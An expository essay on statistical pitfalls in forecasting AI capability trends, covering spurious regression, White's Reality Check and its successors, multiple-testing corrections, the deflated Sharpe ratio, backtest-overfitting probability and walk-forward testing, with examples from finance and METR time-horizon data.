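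Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, demonstrated the general problem by simulation. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. The usual test at the 5% level found a significant relationship about three-quarters of the time. Keeping false positives to 5% would have required a $t$ statistic of about 11.2 instead of 2. Economists call this *spurious regression*. It happens because the errors around the fitted line are not independent. Once a random walk rises above the line, it tends to stay there for a while, so 50 points contain much less information than the formula assumes.

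Fitting a line against time raises the same problem, and a high $R^2$ is especially easy to get from a chart of record-setting models because records can only rise. Suppose eleven records arrive at even intervals, and each beats the last by a random amount whose standard deviation is as large as its average. This series has no tendency to return to a line after departing from it, yet a straight line fitted to it has an $R^2$ of about 0.94. If the standard deviation is half the average, the $R^2$ is about 0.98, the same as METR's. In both cases, the ordinary regression formula gives a margin of error on the slope that is almost four times too narrow.

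None of this casts doubt on the growth itself. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates time horizons without using release dates, so its method did not build in the exponential growth. A random walk with drift also grows exponentially on average. But the $R^2$ cannot show that future models will return to the trend line.

A better diagnostic is the *Durbin–Watson statistic*, which compares each error with the one before:

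$$d = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n} (e_t - e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}$$

*Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1988) examined what happens when analysts fit time trends to random walks. Standard F tests were poor at distinguishing trends from random walks, but the Durbin–Watson statistic was informative. This statistic is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and close to 0 when they are nearly the same.

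Granger and Newbold also recommend running the regression on changes from one period to the next. In one of their examples, a regression explaining British consumption had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. In their simulations, switching to changes cut false alarms from 76% to 8%. When they added independent noise to the random walk, which resembles steady AI progress measured with error, switching to changes cut false alarms from 64% to 8%, but the rate reached 13% with more explanatory variables. Noise in one measurement affects the changes on both sides of it, so using changes does not completely solve the problem.

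### White's Reality Check, step by step

White's test applies to forecasts, so it avoids relying on in-sample fit. For a set of curves and a series $y$, it works as follows:

1. **Score each forecast.** Fit every curve to the data up to one date, forecast the next value, then move forward and repeat. For curve $k$, record the *loss difference*
$$f_{k,t} = (y_t - \hat y_{\text{rival},t})^2 - (y_t - \hat y_{k,t})^2$$
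which is positive when the curve comes closer than the rival.
2. **State the null hypothesis.** No curve is better than the rival on average, so the best expected difference is at most zero:
$$H_0: \max_k E[f_k] \le 0$$
3. **Compute the statistic.** Average each curve's differences over the $n$ forecasts and keep the largest:
$$V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k$$
4. **Resample blocks of time.** Pick a forecast date at random. With probability $1-q$, take the next date as well, and otherwise jump to a new random date. Continue until there are $n$ dates, going back to the start after the last one. This *stationary bootstrap* produces blocks with an average length of $1/q$, which preserve the similarity between neighbouring errors.
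5. **Impose the null.** Using the same resampled dates for every curve, calculate
$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar f^*_k - \bar f_k)$$
where $\bar f^*_k$ is the resampled average. Subtracting $\bar f_k$ makes every curve exactly as good as the rival.
6. **Find the p-value.** Repeat steps 4 and 5 perhaps 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of $V^*$ values that are larger than $V$.

White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of American shares, using 3,654 models, each with a different set of three predictors chosen from 29. The rival was based on the assumption that returns were unpredictable. Over 758 forecasts, the best model had a p-value of 0.107 when treated as the only one tried, and 0.367 after the correction for the search.

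A simpler example shows where the correction comes from. Suppose an analyst tests one curve that is exactly as good as the rival, and standardises its average loss difference so that luck alone gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The curve then has a 5% chance of scoring above 1.64. With ten such curves and independent results, the chance that at least one exceeds 1.64 is 40%. To bring it back to 5%, the threshold has to satisfy

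$$\Phi(c)^{10} = 0.95$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the chance that one curve scores below $c$. The solution is 2.57.

Correlation lowers this threshold. If every pair of curves has a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.1, and if all ten make identical forecasts, it returns to 1.64. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, ignores correlation. The Reality Check accounts for it because step 5 uses the same dates for every curve. This is useful for AI trends, since a straight line, a quadratic and a power law fitted to the same models will usually err in the same direction on the next model.

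### What happened to the trading rules

The best-known application is a study of *technical trading rules*, which tell investors to buy or sell according to patterns in past prices. An earlier study had tested 26 rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index of American shares, from 1897 to 1986, and all 26 did better than staying out of the market. But generations of traders might have tried many more rules and kept only those that worked. *Data-Snooping and Technical Trading Rule Performance*, by Sullivan, Timmermann and White, therefore expanded the set to 7,846 rules and added ten more years of data.

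| Data | Best rule's yearly return | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The correction made the biggest difference in the two recent periods. A rule that earned 9.4% a year looked significant by itself, but the best of 7,846 useless rules would usually have done at least as well.

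The best rule in the long early period, based on a five-day average of prices, easily passed the Reality Check. But when Sullivan and colleagues tracked the same rule over the next ten years in a working-paper version of the study, *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1998), its return fell to 2.8% a year, with a p-value of 0.322. They considered three explanations: the later decade was unusual, the true search had covered more than 7,846 rules, or the market had become more efficient. They thought the last explanation fitted well with falling transaction costs.

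If that is right, the rule had captured a real pattern that later disappeared. The Reality Check corrects for luck in the search, but not for a change in the process that generates the data. An AI forecast could fail the same way if developers ran out of computing power or found a better training method.

### Three later tests

Bad curves make it harder for good ones to pass the Reality Check, because step 5 treats every curve as equal to the rival, even those that forecast terribly. An analyst could therefore hide a real finding by adding hopeless curves to the list.

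Peter Hansen's test of *superior predictive ability* reduces this problem. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) describes its two changes. Hansen divides each curve's average by its standard error, so that a curve with erratic forecasts does not dominate the maximum. He also stops treating a curve as equal to the rival if it is worse by more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors, which is 1.29 with ten forecasts. If five of the ten independent curves in the earlier example are far worse than the rival, the threshold for the others falls from 2.57 to about 2.32. Corradi and Swanson caution that Hansen's test is not always more powerful.

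Both tests only establish whether the best curve beats the rival. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) extends the method to find which curves do. The analyst first compares all the curves with a common threshold and sets aside any that pass. The threshold is lower for the smaller group that remains, and the analyst repeats the comparison until no more curves pass. If three of ten independent curves score above 2.57, the threshold for the other seven falls to 2.44. The procedure limits the chance of even one false winner to about 5% in large samples. Romano and Wolf also suggest using it in reverse, to remove forecasts that are worse than the rival and then average the rest. That may suit AI timelines, where several curves are usually defensible.

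The *model confidence set* compares all the curves with one another, so it does not need a rival. Hansen and colleagues first test whether all the curves are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, they remove the worst curve and test again, stopping when the test no longer finds a difference among those left. At the 95% level, the final set contains the best curve about 95% of the time in large samples. When the data are weak, many curves stay in the set, which Hansen and colleagues consider a strength. With a time-horizon series, the linear, quadratic and power-law shapes would probably all stay in the set, and the analyst would have to report the dates from all three.

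Economists also combine the two approaches. In *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of methods for estimating Singapore's current economic growth, every method that remained in the model confidence set also did significantly better than a random walk.

### Applying the procedure to time horizons

One step of the Reality Check is easy to carry out on METR's data. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 113 days after o3. The random walk, starting from o3, predicts a horizon of 165 minutes for that date. METR's trend line, traced back from its mid-2029 forecast, predicts about 85 minutes. METR measured 137 minutes, so the random walk was off by 0.27 of a doubling and the line by 0.69. The loss difference is

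$$0.27^2 - 0.69^2 \approx -0.40$$

and the line loses this comparison. The two predictions are almost one doubling apart, but METR's intervals for models of that period extended about one doubling in each direction. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, and the test needs many of them.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* lists 15 frontier models from February 2019 to November 2025. If the analyst needs the first eight to fit the curves, only seven are left to forecast. With seven forecasts, the best curve passes the threshold of 2.57 only if its average advantage is at least 0.97 times the standard deviation of its loss differences. With White's 758 forecasts, 0.09 times would be enough. The bootstrap is also unreliable here, because seven errors resampled in blocks of two or three provide only about three separate blocks.

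More data will come only as developers release more models, but simulation can replace the bootstrap. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series from a random walk with drift, adds realistic measurement error, and fits every candidate curve to each one. The p-value is the share of series in which the best curve beats the rival by at least as much as it does in the real data. This p-value is usable with seven forecasts, but it depends on the assumed size of the shocks, and the test will still miss modest advantages.

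Corradi and Swanson explain that errors in a curve's estimated coefficients can also distort the test when there are about as many forecasts as data points used for fitting. In large samples, this distortion disappears if the analyst fits and scores the curves by the same measure. An S-curve fitted to minutes but scored in doublings would not meet this condition, and refitting it to the logarithm of minutes would fix the problem.

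If an analyst makes a one-year forecast every three months, each forecast shares nine months with the next, so one surprisingly strong model can spoil four forecasts in a row. A test that groups the forecasts into blocks then needs at least four forecasts per block, and three years of forecasts contain only three such blocks.

Forecasting only as far as the next release removes the overlap, but also most of the difference between the curves. The exponential and superexponential curves compared earlier, which both start with a four-month doubling, are about 0.01 of a doubling apart after three months and about 0.4 after a year. Short forecasts can show whether it is better to start from the latest model or from the trend line, but they are almost useless for showing whether growth is superexponential, whatever the block length.

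White's proof assumes that the data come from a *stationary* process, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Time horizons grow, so errors measured in minutes would grow with them. Measuring errors in doublings fixes this part of the problem. The newest measurements are also less certain, so an analyst can give them less weight.

A change in the growth rate is harder to handle. White shows that the test also works with curves fitted to a moving window of recent data, which can adapt to moderate changes. But if reasoning models changed the rate in 2024, forecast errors from 2021 are a poor guide to how well an analyst could do by luck in 2026, and dropping the early errors would leave too few for the test. No statistical adjustment can fix this. As the trading rules show, even 90 years of data can mislead after a change.

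The correction for data snooping covers only the curves the researcher lists. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) argues that both the Reality Check and Hansen's test require the researcher to know how many models were tried. In modern machine learning, that number is often hidden or effectively infinite.

An auditor can partly repair this by building a broad list after the fact, as Sullivan and colleagues did when they collected trading rules from textbooks and earlier studies. They argue that omitted rules would matter only if they performed no better than the best listed rule and behaved very differently from those on the list. This is fairly reassuring for AI trends, because most smooth curves fitted to the same models behave alike, but less so for unusual choices of data, such as a single developer's models.

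White's bootstrap also lets several people add to one search. A second analyst needs the first analyst's value of $V$, list of $V^*$ values, resampled dates and rival, but not the individual forecasts. Forecasters could keep a shared record of these for METR's public data and update the p-value whenever someone tries another curve.

These tests are still used regularly in finance. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026), for example, reports p-values from both White's and Hansen's tests for AI trading systems. No published study appears to have applied the Reality Check, Hansen's test, the stepwise procedure or the model confidence set to a series of AI capabilities. Nguyen and Fithian's cross-validation uses a similar method but does not test forecasts of future AI models. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves is closer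 in subject because it scored predictions for later models. It would take little extra work to add a random walk with drift to that comparison and simulate how well the best of the eight would do by luck.

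## Discounting a result for the number of things tried

White's Reality Check requires the forecast errors of every curve in the search. An auditor often has much less, perhaps one published p-value and a rough count of the attempts behind it, but those two numbers are enough for simpler corrections.

Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent tests and the best one has a p-value of 0.02. If none of the effects is real, the chance that at least one p-value is that low is

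$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} = 0.33$$

A third of useless searches of this size would therefore produce a result at least as striking.

### Two error rates and three corrections

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false finding across a set of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of findings that are false. If five of an analyst's 100 findings are false, the false share is only 5%, but the analyst has still made at least one false finding.

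The corrections below aim to hold one of these rates to 5% across $M$ tests.

- **Bonferroni** multiplies every p-value by $M$ and keeps those still below 0.05. In the example, 0.02 becomes 0.40. This is higher than the exact 0.33 because the method makes no assumption about how the tests are related.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with $0.05/M$, the second with $0.05/(M-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. It controls the same rate as Bonferroni and never keeps fewer findings.
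- **Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest rank $b$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05 \times b/M$, and keeps every finding up to that rank.

*… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Harvey, Liu and Zhu, 2016) gives an example with ten tests, all with p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction keeps three findings. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0060, is above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0050 but below Holm's limit of 0.0071 for that rank, so Holm keeps four. A stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg, which is valid however the tests are related, keeps six.

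The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method, which assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, would keep all ten, because even the largest p-value, 0.0466, is below 0.05. If none of the ten effects were real, an average of only 0.5 p-values would fall below 0.05, so finding all ten below it is good evidence that most of the effects are real.

A forecaster who searches many specifications and publishes one striking claim should use a family-wise correction, since that single claim is either right or wrong. An organisation that publishes dozens of trend findings a year and can tolerate a few mistakes can control the false discovery rate instead.

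### Hundreds of stock-market factors

Harvey and colleagues applied these corrections to *factors*, the company characteristics and economic variables that researchers use to explain why some shares earn more than others. They counted 316 factors in 313 papers, nearly all with a $t$ statistic above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If those had been the only factors anyone tried, the Bonferroni correction would have raised the cut-off to 3.78 by 2012.

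Researchers had certainly tried more factors than were published, since journals rarely publish failures. To estimate the missing tests, Harvey and colleagues first used the published $t$ statistics to infer the distribution for all factors tried, and concluded that 71% were missing. For a second estimate, they assumed that they could see every result with a $t$ above 2.57, half of those between 1.96 and 2.57, and none below 1.96. They then found the number of trials and the share of useless factors that best reproduced the published results. With a correlation of 0.2 between factors' returns, they estimated about 1,380 trials.

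Under that second model, keeping the false discovery rate to 1% requires a $t$ of 2.95, and keeping the family-wise error rate to 5% requires 3.91. They recommend that a new factor have a $t$ above 3, but would accept a somewhat lower $t$ for a factor derived from economic theory, because theory leaves less room for searching.

They also argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. Of 296 factors published as significant, 158 failed Bonferroni, 142 failed Holm, and 80 failed a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. Other work seemed to agree. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021) reports that Hou, Xue and Zhang re-examined 452 published market anomalies and found that 65% did not reach a $t$ of 1.96 and 82% did not reach 2.78. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) still cites these figures as evidence that failure is the most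 common outcome.

The main reply is that a factor can fail a strict test and still be real. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, simulated the model that Harvey and colleagues had estimated and found that only about 9% of the factors with a $t$ above 2 were useless. Failing the Bonferroni test left 158 factors unproven by a demanding standard, but it did not show that they were false.

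Chen also gives a simple upper limit on the share of significant results that are luck. If all strategies were useless, about 5% would have a $t$ above 2. When Chen and two coauthors mined accounting data for 29,000 strategies without using any theory, 33% did. At most 5/33 of those, or 15%, can therefore be luck, and a refinement lowers the limit to 9%. Published research should do at least as well as mining without theory, so the limit should hold for it too. On raw returns, the limit rises to 41% when large companies count for more, as they do in most real portfolios.

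Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, also dispute the 65% figure. Only about 26% of the strategies that Hou and colleagues tested had been clearly significant in the original papers, so many of the "failures" had no clear result to replicate. They cite a study of 97 predictors whose returns fell by only 26% between the end of the original data and publication. If the predictors had been pure luck, the returns would have disappeared.

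Chen and Zimmermann make the stronger argument about what "false" means, but their reassuring conclusion doesn't easily apply to AI. They can estimate the effect of searching because they have hundreds of predictors that are only weakly correlated. Analysts of AI progress have a few short series and many closely related ways of fitting them. Forecasting the return of the whole stock market over time is a closer comparison. Chen and Zimmermann's preliminary review of that work found that results replicated poorly and p-values were often above 0.05.

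The exact hurdle is also uncertain. Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, points out that a revised hurdle depends on unpublished results, which researchers have to extrapolate from published ones. A hurdle for AI trend forecasts would likewise depend on charts that were never published.

### How good the best useless trial looks

Another approach is to calculate how well the best of $N$ useless trials would do by luck. Suppose each trial's score, its estimate divided by its standard error, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the trials are independent, the chance that all $N$ scores are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single score is below $x$.

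Two values of $x$ are useful here:

$$a = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right), \qquad b = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

For large $N$, the best score is below $a$ with probability $(1 - 1/N)^N \approx e^{-1}$, or 37%, and below $b$ with probability $e^{-1/e}$, or 69%. The best of many normal scores approximately follows a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Those two probabilities fix its position at $a$ and its width at $b - a$. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is its position plus $\gamma$ times its width, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The expected best score is therefore

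$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx a + \gamma(b - a) = (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

| Independent useless trials | Expected best score | Score the best exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 44 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The best of 44 useless trials beats the expected best 44% of the time, so the last column is the better standard for a claim that someone found by searching.

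An auditor doesn't need a precise count of trials, because the expected best result rises slowly as the count grows. For the 432 specifications considered earlier, the effective number of trials was about 44 but could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 87. Over that range, the expected best result only rises from 2.0 to 2.5.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices. The best version had a *Sharpe ratio* of 1.27. This ratio is a strategy's average return above a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns, and analysts usually state it per year. With four years of random prices, the yearly ratio has a standard error of about 0.5, so 1.27 is roughly 2.5 standard errors above zero. The formula predicts that result for the best of 100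 independent trials, which suggests that the 8,800 similar rules were equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado used the expected maximum to build the *deflated Sharpe ratio*, a probability that compares a strategy with the best of many useless ones:

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR} - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,\widehat{SR} + \frac{\kappa - 1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^2}}\right), \qquad SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\;E[\max\nolimits_N]$$

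$\widehat{SR}$ is the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily returns), and $T$ is the number of periods. $SR_0$ is the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of $N$ independent useless strategies. $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried. The denominator corrects for non-normal returns using their skewness $s$, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and their kurtosis $\kappa$, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both reduce the DSR of a profitable strategy.

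Bailey and López de Prado give the example of a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years of daily returns. They calculate that three independent trials are enough to bring its deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) below 0.95, even though the record looks like strong evidence.

That result depends heavily on $V$. If the yearly Sharpe ratios of the strategies tried have a variance of 0.5, three trials give a DSR of about 0.90. If the strategies differ only by luck, the variance over ten years is about 0.1, three trials give a DSR of 0.99, and it takes nine trials to bring the DSR below 0.95. An auditor therefore needs to know both the number of trials and how much their results varied.

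For a trend forecast, the corresponding score is the $t$ statistic of the slope or of a change in the slope. If only luck separates the trials and the errors are roughly normal, the formula reduces to

$$\text{DSR} \approx \Phi\bigl(t - E[\max\nolimits_N]\bigr)$$

### How long a record a search needs

Bailey and colleagues also turn the calculation around to find the *minimum backtest length*. (A backtest is a simulation of a strategy on past prices.) A useless strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{y}$ after $y$ years, so the best of $N$ is expected to reach a ratio of $S$ unless the record is longer than

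$$y \approx \left(\frac{E[\max\nolimits_N]}{S}\right)^2$$

With five years of data, 45 independent trials are enough to produce a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck, and with two years, seven are enough. Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum record length for a given number of trials as necessary but not sufficient, since a longer record can still be overfitted.

The same idea sets a minimum period of data for claims that AI progress has sped up. Under the earlier assumptions, the old doubling time is seven months, a frontier model appears every three months, and results scatter independently around the trend by half a doubling. Even with no real speed-up, the best of 44 trials would be expected to show growth 82% faster than the old rate over one year, 34% faster over two years and 19% faster over three. A claimed 40% speed-up is therefore well below what luck would be expected to produce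 over one year, and only slightly above it over two.

These limits fall more slowly if surprises add up from one model to the next, as in a random walk, because precision then improves only with the square root of time, as it does for the Sharpe ratio.

Overfitting can also make a forecast worse than having no new information. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose performance tends to return to a long-run level, and those that had performed best did worst afterwards. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the best trading rule on random prices had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the data used to choose it and −0.18 on new data. Something similar could happen with AI trends. If models scatter around a steady trend line, a recent window that ends with an unusually strong model will make growth look fast, and the next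 few models will probably make it look as if growth has slowed.

### A trend and a change in the trend

Suppose a straight line through 15 models' log time horizons has an $R^2$ of 0.97. The slope's $t$ statistic is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(n-2)}{1-R^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 13}{0.03}} \approx 20$$

If the errors were independent, it would take tens of billions of trials with a true slope of zero to have an even chance of seeing an estimated slope this far from zero.

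The errors are probably not independent, so this overstates the evidence. In the worst case, the series is a random walk, and the ordinary formula makes the margin of error on a 15-point slope about 4.5 times too narrow. Correcting for this lowers $t$ to about 4.6. If we then subtract 2.2, the $t$ expected from the best of 44 useless trials, the DSR is still about 0.99.

Suppose the same analyst lets the line curve and finds an acceleration with a $t$ of 2.3. That would pass an ordinary test, but it is barely above the highest $t$ expected from 44 useless trials. The DSR is about 0.53, and the best of 44 independent useless trials would reach 2.3 about 38% of the time.

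With only 15 models and three coefficients to estimate, large $t$ statistics arise by chance more often, which raises that 38% to 59%. But treating 432 similar specifications as 44 independent ones can overstate the effect of the search. If every pair of specifications has a correlation of exactly 0.9, the largest of the 432 $t$ statistics exceeds 2.3 by chance only about 8% of the time in a long series. An acceleration this weak is poor evidence under either assumption, though how poor depends on how similar the specifications are.

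The evidence for the 2024 break that Epoch AI found in the ECI is stronger. The sup-F test, which allows for the search over dates, gave a p-value of about 0.015. If the choice of index, models and first year amounted to five independent attempts, the p-value would rise to 0.07. But reasoning models are a plausible cause of the break, so Harvey and colleagues' argument for a lower hurdle when theory supports a finding applies here too.

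Correcting for the number of things tried therefore matters mainly for claims that the trend in AI capabilities has changed, and hardly affects the claim that capabilities have been growing along a trend.

### When the reader needs a date

One objection is that people planning for advanced AI want to know when a capability will arrive, and a significance test only checks whether the slope differs from zero. The trends fitted from METR's three start dates all have slopes well above zero, but the dates they imply for a one-month horizon are more than a year apart.

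The objection is largely right. A test of whether growth exists is useful only for answering someone who doubts it. Treating every statistically insignificant acceleration as zero would also repeat the confusion that Chen criticises. It could harm a planner who would lose more by missing a real speed-up than by preparing for a false one.

Searching still matters to that planner, because it tends to exaggerate the estimate that the date depends on. The remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves a surprising estimate part of the way back towards what the forecaster would otherwise expect:

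$$r = r_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat r - r_0)$$

Here $r_0$ is the long-run growth rate, $\hat r$ is the new estimate, $\sigma$ is its standard error, and $\tau$ is how much the forecaster expects true growth rates to differ from the long-run rate. Chen and Zimmermann report that similar methods reduce published stock-market returns by only 10–15% on average.

Suppose the long-run doubling time is seven months and a recent window gives four months, with a $t$ of 2.3 for the difference in growth rates. If $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, shrinkage moves the growth rate halfway back to the long-run rate, which makes the doubling time 5.1 months. A 12-hour horizon would then grow to a working month in 19 months, compared with 15 at the recent rate and 27 at the long-run rate.

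If $\tau$ is twice $\sigma$, the answer is 17 months, and if $\tau$ is half of $\sigma$, it is 23 months. Finance researchers can estimate $\tau$ from hundreds of predictors, but AI forecasters have seen at most two or three changes in the growth rate. They therefore have to choose $\tau$ mostly by judgement, and they should choose it before seeing which date it gives.

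## Holding back part of the record

Corrections for searching estimate how much luck could have helped a forecast. A more direct check is to fit the trend to the earlier AI models, predict the later ones and see how close the predictions come. Statisticians call the later models a *hold-out*.

A hold-out gives full protection only the first time the analyst looks at it. Suppose a useless specification has a one in ten chance of predicting the held-out models well enough to look convincing. An analyst who sees it fail can change the start date and try again, and after seven independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 52%. By then the analyst has used the held-out models to choose the specification, so they are no longer out-of-sample.

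*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that analysts usually know roughly what happened in the held-out period and may use that knowledge without meaning to. Someone who fits a trend in 2026 to models released before 2024 already knows that reasoning models came next, and may prefer a curve that steepens.

Holding back data also makes the trend harder to estimate when the series is short. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* had only 15 frontier models. Holding back the last five would leave ten for fitting the trend and exclude the models most informative about the current rate of progress.

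### Using every half of the data

Bailey and colleagues replace the single hold-out with many, in a method they call *combinatorially symmetric cross-validation*. They designed it for trading strategies, but it works on any set of $N$ specifications that have a score for each period:

1. Make a table with one column for each specification and one row for each period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number $S$ of equal blocks, keeping them in order of time.
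3. Take half of the blocks as training data and find the specification that scores best on them.
4. Find that specification's rank $r$ on the other half, where 1 is the worst and $N$ the best.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks, and count how often the winner falls below the median.

The share of splits in which it does is the *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO):

$$\text{PBO} = \frac{\text{number of splits with } r < (N+1)/2}{\binom{S}{S/2}}$$

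Dividing the record into sixteen blocks and training on eight of them gives 12,870 possible splits. If the training half contains no useful information, the strategy that performs best there should fall below the median in the other half about half the time. Bailey and colleagues use the share of splits in which this happens to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), and suggest rejecting a strategy when the PBO is above 5%.

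They tested the method on simulated strategies. All but one had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole record, and the last had a ratio of 0, 1 or 2:

| Sharpe ratio of the last strategy | 100 strategies, 1,000 days | 200 strategies, 1,000 days | 100 strategies, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 1 | 70–80% | 75–85% | 40–50% |
| 2 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 0–4% |

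Overfitting is more likely with more strategies and less likely with more data. The first row is near 100% instead of 50% because Bailey and colleagues adjusted each record so that its gains and losses cancelled exactly. A strategy that did well in one half therefore had to do badly in the other.

They also tested the method on their earlier monthly trading rule. On random prices, where the best version had reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, the PBO was 55%. When they added a small real effect at the start of each month, the best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%. The method therefore distinguished a real pattern from a lucky one when the in-sample results looked similar. Its estimates differed from a theoretical calculation by about 2 percentage points on average and 10 at most, and nearly all the errors were on the cautious side.

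A high PBO does not always mean the specifications are bad, because if they are all equally good, the winner on one half will often fall below the median on the other. This could easily happen with time horizons, because the linear, quadratic and power-law curves fit them about equally well. Hiding failed attempts makes the PBO too low. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing the specification that gives the lowest PBO, since that would be another search.

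### Why the method suits trends badly

A series of 15 AI models is long enough for about four blocks of three or four models each. Four blocks give six splits, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting can only be a multiple of one sixth, and only zero meets the 5% standard. The six splits also reuse the same few models, so they provide much less evidence than six independent tests.

The order of the blocks is a bigger problem. Only one of the six splits trains on the first two blocks and tests on the last two, as a forecaster would have to. Another does the reverse and uses the newest models to predict GPT-2. When the first and last blocks are the training data, the test covers only the middle, where most reasonable curves agree. More blocks would not help, because with 16 of them, only one of the 12,870 splits trains on the earlier half and tests on the later half.

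The method also treats the blocks as interchangeable. That may be roughly true of a trading strategy's returns in different quarters, but developers trained models differently in 2021 and 2025. If the growth rate changed in 2024, that change could make a specification do well on one half and badly on the other, and the PBO would count this as overfitting.

*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds trading systems, makes a similar objection. Forecasters in 2024 know things that nobody could have known in 2020, so forecasts from the two years are not interchangeable. Saks proposes going through the forecasts in order of publication. At each date, the analyst takes the forecast that ranks first on the data so far and checks whether it falls below the median in the next period. This is a sensible repair, but Saks gives only the rates expected if forecasters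 have no skill, which are close to 50%, and does not report how often the leading AI forecasts actually fell below the median.

### Walk-forward testing

Economists usually test forecasts by moving through the record in order. A *walk-forward* test has four steps:

1. Choose a first date with enough earlier data to fit the trend.
2. Fit the specification using only what was known on that date.
3. Forecast a fixed distance ahead, such as 12 months, and record the error.
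4. Move the date forward, refit and repeat until the data run out.

The fit can use all the data up to each date (an *expanding window*) or only the most recent years (a *rolling window*). The forecast distance should stay fixed because errors grow with it. Otherwise, one curve could look better than another only because more of its forecasts were short.

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) used an expanding window to compare six ways of forecasting Canadian unemployment and inflation. For each forecast length, it scored all six on the same dates, so none had an easier period. There were 57 test dates for forecasts up to six months ahead but 45 for twelve months, because checking a longer forecast requires data from further ahead.

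Walk-forward testing does not prevent data snooping by itself, since an analyst can run the whole test on 432 specifications and report the best one. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) addresses this by using forecasts through 1999 to choose the model's settings and forecasts for 2000 to 2024 to judge the result. AI series are too short to split this way, because a series of 15 models leaves only about seven forecasts for both steps.

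An analyst who uses all seven to choose the best specification should therefore correct its score for the search, for example with the simulated version of White's Reality Check. The analyst could also apply the block method to the walk-forward errors, so that every entry in the table comes from a real forecast, but each of the four blocks would then contain only one or two forecasts.

### Scores that nobody had at the time

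A walk-forward test can still use information from the future if someone has revised the data. For example, agencies often correct their first estimates of economic growth. A fair test has to use the first estimates, since forecasters had only those at the time. Economists call a dated copy of the data a *vintage*.

Few earlier versions of AI capability data exist. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, so any test that starts earlier relies on measurements that nobody had then. The revisions are also large. METR's enlarged task suite of January 2026 lowered the GPT-4 horizons and raised GPT-5's, adding between 1.3 and 1.8 doublings to the measured growth between them. A steep curve fitted to the old measurements could therefore look too fast when scored on the old suite but about right on the new one.

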